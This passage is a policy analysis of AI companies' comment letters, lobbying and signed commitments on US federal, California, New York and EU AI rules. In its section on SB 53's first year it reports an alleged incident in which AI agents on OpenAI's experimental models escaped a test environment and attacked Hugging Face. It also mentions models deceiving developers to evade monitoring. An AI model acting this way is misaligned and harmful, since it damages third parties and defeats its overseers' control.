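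Some commenters asked for requirements, possibly good ones, that they would not have had to meet themselves. Mozilla wanted the Bureau to ask developers about their training data and bias test results, and Palisade Research wanted interviews with developers' employees. Mozilla's questions about open-source work were closer to its own experience. The rule's definition of covered persons included individuals, and Mozilla asked what a programmer would have to do after contributing in their spare time to a project that later crossed the threshold.

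### What the letters showed about cost

All three trade associations divided the Bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours a year by 15 companies and called the result, 333 hours each, too low. The Chamber described 333 hours as the most the Bureau expected a respondent to need, but it is the lowest average consistent with the estimate. If only five companies had exceeded the thresholds, the average would have been 1,000 hours.

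CCIA cited industry experience, SIIA its members' experience and the Chamber a survey of its members, but none of them gave a figure. The companies that had answered the January survey must have known roughly how long it took. If an association had reported that one member spent 900 hours on it, the Bureau could have checked that claim. The Bureau could also have asked the survey's recipients directly.

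The complaint was weak evidence without a figure, because trade associations usually call official paperwork estimates too low. Suppose an association would do so 95% of the time when the estimate is much too low and 80% of the time when it is about right. One complaint would then raise an official's confidence that the estimate is much too low from 50% to 54%. Three independent complaints would raise it to 63%, but these were probably not independent, since the associations did the same division and asked for much the same change.

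The staff time needed for reporting was probably a minor cost. If the work took ten times as many hours as the Bureau estimated, at $200 an hour, and 15 companies split the cost equally, each would have paid about $670,000 a year. That is less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

A leak could have harmed developers far more than the hours spent reporting. The Bureau had promised to keep the answers confidential, but CCIA and the Chamber asked it to exempt them from public records requests, and SIIA asked whether it would. SIIA also cited recent breaches of government-held information and objected to sending answers by email. Hinckley Allen asked how the government would protect the data from Chinese hackers and suggested that the answers might guide future export controls. The requests for better security are more believable than the complaints about hours. Secure submission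 would not have weakened the rule, so an association that only wanted to reduce the burden would have had little reason to ask for it.

An official could also have learned from the fact that none of the three associations asked the Bureau to withdraw the rule or raise the 10^26 threshold. Suppose the Chamber, which often fights federal rules in court, would call for withdrawal 70% of the time if a rule were very costly to its members and 20% of the time if it were not. An official who initially saw a 50% chance that this rule was very costly would then lower that estimate to 27% because the Chamber didn't call for withdrawal.

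But there are other explanations for the Chamber's restraint. The executive order required the department to collect these reports, so the Bureau could not have dropped them. The election was less than four weeks away, and the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order. An association that expected repeal had little reason to fight the rule. The rule would also have covered few of the Chamber's members, so it could have been very costly to those companies without being a priority for the Chamber.

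SIIA warned that the schedule might burden start-ups, although the Bureau expected to cover no start-ups. The concern makes more sense as a prediction, because the Bureau expected the number of covered companies to grow as AI advanced. The Bureau also planned to update the thresholds, which might limit that growth. Mozilla addressed the risk directly by asking for a review every six months.

### The end of the order behind the rule

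President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Bureau had not issued a final rule, and the quarterly reports never began. The revocation removed the instruction to collect this information, but not the government's power to ask for it under a separate law, the Defense Production Act. The Center for AI Policy's advice to seek explicit authority from Congress looks sensible in hindsight, because a new president can revoke an order alone but can't repeal a statute.

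The new administration cancelled the whole executive order behind the rule. The order covered much more than reporting, and the administration would presumably have cancelled it even if the reports had taken very little time. The rule's end is therefore no evidence that complying would have been expensive.

As a result, nobody can tell which commenters were right. Nobody knows how many hours a year of quarterly reports would have taken companies, whether the rule would have discouraged open-source developers, as the Center for Data Innovation feared, or whether six months' notice would have helped the government prepare for a dangerous model. The January 2024 survey is the closest thing to a trial of the rule, but the Defense Production Act keeps companies' answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

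### How much evidence AI commenters cite

Officials can still judge a letter by how well it supports its claims. Tran and colleagues also counted the sources cited in the 2,664 comments they studied from AI dockets. They did not name the dockets and included only those that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report, so their sample may not include comments on the abandoned reporting proposal.

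Businesses cited about four sources in a comment of typical length. In comments of equal length, trade associations and coalitions cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Chance could explain the differences among these four groups, but not the gap between them and businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

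Tran and colleagues also found that businesses did not cite their own work more than other commenters did, contrary to their expectation and to earlier research on public health. Thirty-eight commenters, 5% of those studied for self-citation, produced 55% of the self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. An official worried about commenters who mainly cite themselves should therefore look at the particular organisation and not only at its type. However, when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

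Citing fewer sources doesn't make a business's letter less useful, because the evidence a regulator most needs from a company is its own cost records, which are unlikely to appear in research articles. The study also did not examine how commenters used each source, so it counted a citation of an irrelevant report the same as a citation of the best study available.

In the Chamber's letter on the reporting proposal, the only footnote links to the proposal itself. CCIA cited one outside document and SIIA two, while Mozilla linked to about two dozen, many of them its own. Mozilla's letter looks far better supported, but it contains no more information about the cost of reporting than the other three. A single page from a covered developer stating how many hours its staff spent on the January survey would have been more useful for estimating that cost than all four letters.

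### Ten thousand answers about the AI Action Plan

The large developers did sign their own letters a few months later. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed an order calling for a national AI Action Plan, and the White House issued a request for information on what the plan should contain. NITRD, the federal computing research programme that helped run the request, published 10,068 responses.

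Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the responses closely and used a language model to sort all 10,068 by type of author and by outlook. The six outlooks included "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk", and each response could have two. In a trial, two models agreed on the type of author about 99% of the time and on the outlook about 85% of the time. This shows that the labels were fairly consistent, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

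After 485 responses were discarded as vague or off-topic, 16 remained from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". This last group also includes individuals, trade associations and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. The study's percentages for civil society therefore combine responses from the Chamber of Commerce, civil rights groups and thousands of private citizens.

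The close reading is more informative, and it shows that the large companies disagreed. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon wanted speed and few restrictions. Microsoft and IBM emphasized trust, documentation and voluntary standards more. Anthropic asked the government to build up its ability to test models for national security risks, and said developers should have to run such tests if there was evidence of critical risks. IBM and Meta wanted companies to be free to publish model weights, while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some weights.

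If some of these companies were behind the associations' letters of October 2024, an official reading them would have seen none of these differences. The associations asked for fewer reports and better security, which OpenAI and Anthropic could both have accepted while disagreeing about whether the government should require tests at all. The American Petroleum Institute's letters similarly hid its members' disagreements over methane.

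A label, like an association's name, can hide differences between companies. Carvão and colleagues class both Amazon and Anthropic as national security hawks, but Amazon asked for more investment in classified computing, which it sells, while Anthropic asked for export controls and testing. Companies' requests often matched their businesses. Meta, which then released its main models openly, opposed export controls on open weights. Anthropic already tested its models for dangerous capabilities, so a duty to test would have cost it less than it would a competitor that didn't. Anthropic's request could still be sincere, but an official couldn't treat it as a costly concession.

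*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the same letters with those in the finished plan. Individuals wrote mainly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups wrote more about its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

Comparing topics doesn't show that companies' letters shaped the plan. The order behind the plan already aimed to strengthen American dominance in AI and spare companies burdensome requirements, so the White House may have agreed with the companies before reading their letters. The comparison also doesn't show which side a writer took, since letters for and against export controls share a topic. To find out whether the letters changed anything, researchers would need a draft of the plan from before the letters arrived, and the White House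 published none.

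## California's and New York's frontier AI laws and who wrote for and against them

California and New York have each passed a frontier AI law, and California's has been in force long enough to show some effects. Neither law went through an agency docket. Firms gave their views mostly in letters to legislators and governors, which work differently from comments on a federal rule.

An agency has to answer significant comments, but legislators and governors can act on a bill without answering any letters about it. Letter writers can also bargain openly, and California's committees record positions such as "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended". Regulators can usually learn more from the amendments a firm requests than from whether it supports or opposes the bill.

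Legislators also amend bills while letters are still arriving. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the governor about California's first bill, then to the Assembly's speaker four days later, on 19 August 2024, because a committee had substantially amended the text in between. When the second bill reached a hearing in September 2025, six days after its latest amendments, the California State Assembly warned in its analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. A group listed as an opponent may therefore have objected to a clause that is no longer in the bill.

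### The two California bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and then commissioned a group of experts to recommend another approach. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, follows some of their advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
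|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with 10^26 operations or more, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the full duties | All developers of such models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Take reasonable measures against critical harm, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a risk summary with each new model |
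| Outside audit | Required | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have let the state decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and cloud companies to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to write its own framework. The state can penalise a developer for failing to publish its framework, breaking it or making misleading statements about it. Smaller developers of frontier models have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses, but they must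 also report serious incidents.

The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

### Who wrote about SB 1047

Five large developers sent letters. Meta, Google and Microsoft wrote against the bill (CalMatters, 2024), and OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote. Most of the other writers were outside the bill's scope. They included Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, and Y Combinator, a start-up funder that circulated a letter signed by more than 130 founders. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote jointly on behalf of open-source AI. Two coalitions asked for a veto, one led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and another described in Chamber of Progress'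 *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

| Writer | Date in 2024 | Position on SB 1047 | Would the bill have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | June | Against | Probably |
| Google and Microsoft | By mid-August | Against | Probably |
| Anthropic | 23 July | Support if amended | Yes |
| Anthropic | 21 August | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2 August | Against | No, but it owns stakes in developers |
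| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | 8 August | Wanted changes to protect open source | Unlikely |
| OpenAI | 21 August | Against, wanted federal rules instead | Probably |
| Chamber of Progress and seven others | 28 August | Veto | No, but some members might have been |
| California Chamber of Commerce and 13 others | 6 September | Veto | No, but some members might have been |

The two coalition letters have 22 signatures from 21 organisations, because the Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both. The California Land Title Association and an association of advertisers, neither of which trains AI models, signed the second letter.

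Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, posted in late August that California should probably pass the bill. He had warned about dangerous AI for years, so he may have been sincere, but the post did not commit xAI to anything. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to reveal their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

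### Similar developers on opposite sides

Anthropic (2024) wrote in its July letter that it had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks. SB 1047's safety framework requirement would therefore have added little burden for any of the three, yet OpenAI and Google opposed the bill.

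Other parts of the bill explain some of the difference. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing, so the bill would have required them to check their customers. Meta released its models for anyone to download and alter, and it feared being held responsible for what other people did with them. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes its complaint about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".

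OpenAI's objection is harder to trace to a cost. OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies should handle frontier AI as a matter of national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It requested no amendments. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the letter did not criticise a single provision. That is nearly right, though OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing safety protocols. A company could make the same argument against any state law, whatever its cost, so the letter provided almost no evidence of what SB 1047 would cost.

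Two days later, a group of former employees warned the governor in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that AI companies might create systems that pose a risk of critical harm. A company's signature represents its management's position, and the staff who know most about its safety practices may disagree.

Anthropic may have taken its position because its leaders believed AI could soon cause a catastrophe, because the bill would add little to its costs, or because it wanted to burden rivals. The reason affects what an official can infer from its letter about the cost of the bill. Suppose the official starts with even odds that a large developer could afford to comply. A firm interested only in profit might call the burden feasible with probability 0.5 if the bill was affordable and 0.1 if it was not, so its letter would raise the official's confidence to 83%. A firm that feared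 a catastrophe might accept even an expensive bill. If its probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3, the same letter would raise the official's confidence to only 67%.

Anthropic's requests are evidence against the third explanation. It asked the legislature to drop the customer checks, abolish the planned regulator, shorten the list of enforceable duties and give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents. All of these changes would have reduced its competitors' compliance costs too, much as the fewer methane inspections ExxonMobil supported would have helped small producers. One other request might have favoured Anthropic. It wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe if weaknesses in their safety frameworks had contributed to it, and a company that thought its own framework was the best would have the least to fear from that rule.

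The legislature adopted some of these changes. In its second letter, Anthropic (2024) said the new text was about halfway between the original and what it had wanted, and that it was not certain the benefits outweighed the costs. It also listed the parts it still disliked, including the incident deadline. A letter that concedes points to both sides is more useful to officials than one that only argues, because they can check each point separately.

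### Why firms outside the thresholds objected

Supporters of SB 1047 told start-ups that the bill would not affect them because it covered only models costing over $100 million. Many start-ups and investors still opposed it and gave several reasons in their letters.

Andreessen Horowitz expected the thresholds to reach start-ups later. The bill would have let a new state body change them from 2027, and the firm predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. Its evidence was weak. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that was the threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered (training it further for a particular use). The threshold for a new model was more than three times higher. The three models also came from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The firm added that several start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but raising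 that much is different from spending it on a single model.

The firm made a stronger argument about start-ups that modify other companies' models, complaining that the bill set no minimum cost for such changes. Anthropic, which was more sympathetic to the bill, also asked for a minimum of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Because writers on both sides had identified this gap in the July text, an official could be fairly confident that it was real.

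Firms also worried about losing access to other companies' open models. If developers became liable for what others did with their open models, they might stop releasing them, and start-ups that build on those models would have to pay for alternatives. A start-up can therefore have a stake in a law that doesn't cover it. The California Chamber of Commerce compared the bill to holding an engine designer responsible for every car that someone might later build around the engine. Meta's letter was the most direct evidence that developers might stop releasing open models, since Meta would make that decision for its own, but Meta also had an interest in making the threat sound serious.

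Y Combinator has since co-sponsored another of Wiener's bills, SB 1074, which would stop platforms worth at least $1 trillion from favouring their own products. The California Legislature's analysis lists Google among the opponents. Y Combinator opposed a rule that it thought would burden its start-ups but supported one that would restrain the large companies they compete with, so ideology explains less of its position than it might seem to.

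Andreessen Horowitz also argued that compliance costs would hurt start-ups "to the benefit of big tech". If the large companies had expected that benefit, at least one of Google, Meta and Microsoft might have backed the bill, but all three opposed it. They may have expected some advantage over small firms but thought the direct costs would be larger. Either way, the case that large companies stood to gain from raising rivals' costs is weaker here than the accusation suggests.

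### Who wrote about SB 53

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the Assembly's committee listed on either side of SB 53. The committee listed dozens of supporters, mostly advocacy groups, safety organisations and unions, but also some small technology companies such as Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. Summaries of such lists can mislead officials. In April 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee described "a host of tech companies" as supporters of SB 1047, but the best-known developers soon opposed it or asked for major changes.

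OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear on the SB 53 list. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended. As with the federal reporting proposal of 2024, the list can't show which members of these groups agreed with their positions.

The same organisations have objected both to burdening small firms and to exempting them. In 2024 the California Chamber's coalition warned that SB 1047 would devastate start-ups and small businesses. In their 2025 joint letter, the three associations objected that SB 53 focused on large developers and exempted small ones, which might build equally dangerous models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They called this consistent with their earlier position, and they had said in 2024 that a threshold based on size would miss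 dangerous small models. Both arguments may be correct, but if an association would object whether or not a bill exempts small firms, its objection is no evidence about how the bill treats them.

Their specific requests were easier to assess. They wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, more flexibility when a company can't establish the facts within 15 days, and no duty for developers to explain redactions in published documents. An official could judge the second request by asking a developer how long its last incident investigation took.

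By September 2025 the legislature had already amended the bill to meet many objections. It had removed the outside audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections.

SB 53 resembles what Anthropic had requested in July 2024. Developers choose what goes into their frameworks, the state mainly enforces publication and honesty, and companies have 15 days to report an incident. Cloud companies don't have to check their customers. But SB 53 left out the liability clause that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

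Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore good evidence that the law would place little burden on a developer like Anthropic. In its letter, the company described the requirements as practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. It also argued that, without a law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to keep up with one another. Neither argument shows that the published frameworks prevent harm. A law that only makes companies continue what they already do will prevent harm mainly if some of them would otherwise have stopped.

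### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the attorney general can now seek at most $1 million and $3 million. California's maximum penalty was also cut to a tenth of its original size before its law took effect.

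New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic had told California in 2024 that such a short deadline would distract people responding to the incident. A developer that operates in both states will have to meet New York's deadline for any incident covered by both laws, so the 15 days that industry won in California will often make little difference.

Some opposition came in forms other than letters. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. Like an expensive comment, this spending doesn't show what the RAISE Act would cost the donors, because they might spend as much to discourage stricter bills elsewhere.

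A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system. The office opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and the attorney general announced a new enforcement unit a week later. EconoTimes reported these steps without mentioning a call for comments on implementing rules. If the office proposes rules, New York law will normally require it to invite comments. Officials could then compare the commenters with the registered companies to see which signatories the law covers. Nobody could do this with the federal proposal of 2024.

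Large developers will also pay assessments to fund the state's oversight. Staff time and legal advice will probably cost them more, but the assessments could give officials one definite figure for part of the cost of a frontier AI law.

### The first year of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework, a duty that SB 53 adds to what developers were already doing voluntarily.

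A more serious case followed in July. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a flawed test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and the state sued in November.

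The lawsuit's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. This gives some support to Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 claim that existing law already covered many of the harms at issue. But the state could sue only after the attack. It accuses OpenAI of testing models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026), and a law about safeguards is meant to prevent harm before it happens.

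SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. A "critical safety incident" generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An attack on a software platform that injured nobody would have to fit the exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The legislature had narrowed the definition in September 2025 to meet opponents' concerns, so that several categories covered only incidents that cause harm. If the attack falls outside the definition, that change reduced the information California receives about the kind of event the law was meant to reveal.

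Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents developers have reported. The Office of Emergency Services keeps the reports confidential and will publish its first anonymised summary in or after January 2027. The attorney general will do the same for reports from employees. Neither summary has to cover costs, so even then officials will have no public figure to compare with the associations' complaints.

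### Predictions that officials can now check

In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California, and Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats that she feared companies would move or withhold their models from the state. Because SB 1047 was vetoed, nobody can test either prediction directly. SB 53 provides only a weak test because it requires much less, but OpenAI released a new model about a month after that law took effect. Wiener has pointed out that technology companies also threatened to leave over California's 2018 privacy law and stayed.

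Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and the best open models are now Chinese. SB 1047 can't have caused that shift, though passing it might have weakened the American position further.

Later events have given less support to the argument that California should leave frontier AI regulation to Washington. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would duplicate federal efforts, and OpenAI cited President Biden's executive order as one of them. President Trump revoked the order five months later, and the reporting rule based on it never took effect. Anthropic had warned in August 2024 that Congress probably wouldn't act in time.

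Opponents also disagreed with Anthropic about how soon the dangers would arrive. The California Chamber's coalition wrote in September 2024 that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent". Anthropic thought serious misuse was possible within one to three years, and had also warned that AI systems might act destructively on their own. The attack on Hugging Face, 22 months after the coalition's letter, was far from a catastrophe but much closer to Anthropic's forecast than to the coalition's.

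In 2025 the associations predicted that SB 53 would punish developers for paperwork errors. Neither the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex nor the Hugging Face lawsuit concerns a paperwork error, though a year is too short to rule out such cases.

There will soon be better evidence on whether the thresholds will spread to start-ups, as Andreessen Horowitz feared. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Unlike the body that SB 1047 would have created, the department can't change them itself, so start-ups would have another chance to write to the legislature before that happened.

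## The EU code and the 2026 open-weight statement as other signatures by AI firms

Companies made no commitments when they signed letters to legislators about California's and New York's AI laws. But AI developers have also signed documents that commit them to particular conduct, and officials can compare what the firms do with what they promised. The most important of these documents is a code of practice that the European Commission, the EU's executive, released in July 2025.

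### Signing the EU code

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the main ones. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code to clarify what these duties require, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

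The Act binds every provider, whether or not it signs the code. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), signatories will use the code to show that they comply, and other companies have to show it some other way. The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

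A signature therefore shows that a firm prefers the code to proving its compliance alone, but not that it approves of the law. If following the code would cost a developer €10 million a year and proving compliance its own way would cost €12 million, it would sign even if it thought both were a waste of money. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If that is even partly true, their signatures are even weaker evidence of approval.

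| Position on the code | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 13 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney and others |

xAI's partial signature is the most informative because it shows officials which duties the company would rather meet in its own way. xAI accepted the safety chapter but not the other two, which fits its lawsuit against California's law on disclosing training data. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret because it covered all three chapters.

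The list has also shrunk. Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first to sign, but the European Commission listed 21 in September 2026, not counting xAI. The Commission's earlier list included Accexible, Cyber Institute and other little-known firms that are no longer listed. A small firm that doesn't build large models gives up almost nothing by signing, so the number of signatories was never a good measure of support for the code.

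A signatory that ignored the code faced no fine in the first year, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €100 billion is €3 billion, while California's law allows at most $1 million per violation. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under draft rules from October, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

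Signing the code has not guaranteed that officials hear about problems directly. OpenAI had signed it, but Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. According to 高 (2026), in the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Benifei also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

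### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

The White House had already collected voluntary promises from AI companies that carried no penalties. Seven firms made eight commitments in July 2023, eight more firms joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models can and can't do.

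*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, had the six highest scores.

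Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Three indicators covered this commitment, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned the only eight points awarded.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A developer has good reason not to publish how it guards its weights, and most of the commitments didn't require publication. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely don't develop models and so have few weights to guard. On the other hand, the scoring relied on companies' own accounts, which may be flattering. The study also didn't compare signatories with firms that didn't sign, so it can't show whether signing changed anyone's conduct.

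A promise that 20 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check because they agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. Regulators therefore could not assume that every company that signed had kept the promise.

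### The open-weight statement

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published a statement urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the statement to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese labs and accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training a model on Fable 5's outputs.

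The signatories to Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) made no commitments, such as to release a model or to test one before release. Almost all of them sell something that would be worth more if open models spread.

| What they sell or do | First signatories | What they gain from open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell Technologies | More customers who run models on their own hardware |
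| Open-weight models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to release their own products |
| Cloud services, business software and security | Box, CrowdStrike, IBM, Microsoft, Palantir, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Models they can host or build into products |
| AI search and coding tools | Perplexity, Replit | Cheaper models to build on |
| Hosting, ranking or supporting open projects | Arena, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla | More projects and users |
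| Funding or lobbying for start-ups | American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the companies they back |
| Minerals | Mariana Minerals | Little, except as a user of AI |

Nvidia and most of the other signatories would probably have signed the 2026 open-weight statement whether restrictions would make the country safer or only poorer. Their signatures are good evidence that they expected restrictions to cost them money. Security researchers should judge their argument that open models help cyber defenders more than attackers.

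OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not initially sign the 2026 open-weight statement. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) pointed out that these companies led in closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. Their absence looked like an admission of self-interest. But Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories on the same Friday, including OpenAI, and Google joined over the weekend.

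By Calvert's reasoning, officials should take notice when the seller of a closed model defends open ones. Yet two days before the statement, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI may not have changed its mind. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and opposed only "premature restrictions", so a company that wanted restrictions next year could sign sincerely. OpenAI also has an open model of its own.

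Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies that had signed the open-weight statement by 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives more than 270 a day later, including Amazon, Cohere and SpaceX. Microsoft and IBM are in effect listed twice, because their subsidiaries GitHub and Red Hat also signed. The 245 or so later signatories added their names to a text that was already public and offered no new evidence.

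Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign the open-weight statement. In the company's reply, chief executive Dario Amodei agreed with much of the statement but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. An official can ask experts to assess both claims. The refusal itself is less informative, since Anthropic sells closed models and had a commercial reason not to sign.

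Meta signed the 2026 open-weight statement, which bound it to nothing, and refused the EU code, while Anthropic did the reverse. An official who just counted the signatures would have learned only that each company signed one document and declined the other.

### Five developers and the regulator each wants

By autumn 2026 the largest developers had published more detailed positions, and an official can learn more from how they differ. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these positions.

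| Company | Who would check new models | Power to stop a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new government agency | Yes, if the risk of catastrophe is significant | Yes, with assessors possibly assigned at random |
| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision | No, developers certify their own models | Annual, by established audit firms |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator that licenses models and data centres | Yes, by refusing a licence | Outside testing as part of licensing |
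| OpenAI | The existing federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not addressed | Yes, required by state laws |
| Meta | Nobody before release, but the government sees partly trained models | No | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's entry comes from a document three years older than the rest, so it may no longer describe what the company wants. In 2023 Microsoft proposed requiring companies to know their cloud customers, but a year later it opposed SB 1047, which included such a duty. It may have objected to other parts of the bill, but a general proposal is easier to support than a duty with a penalty attached.

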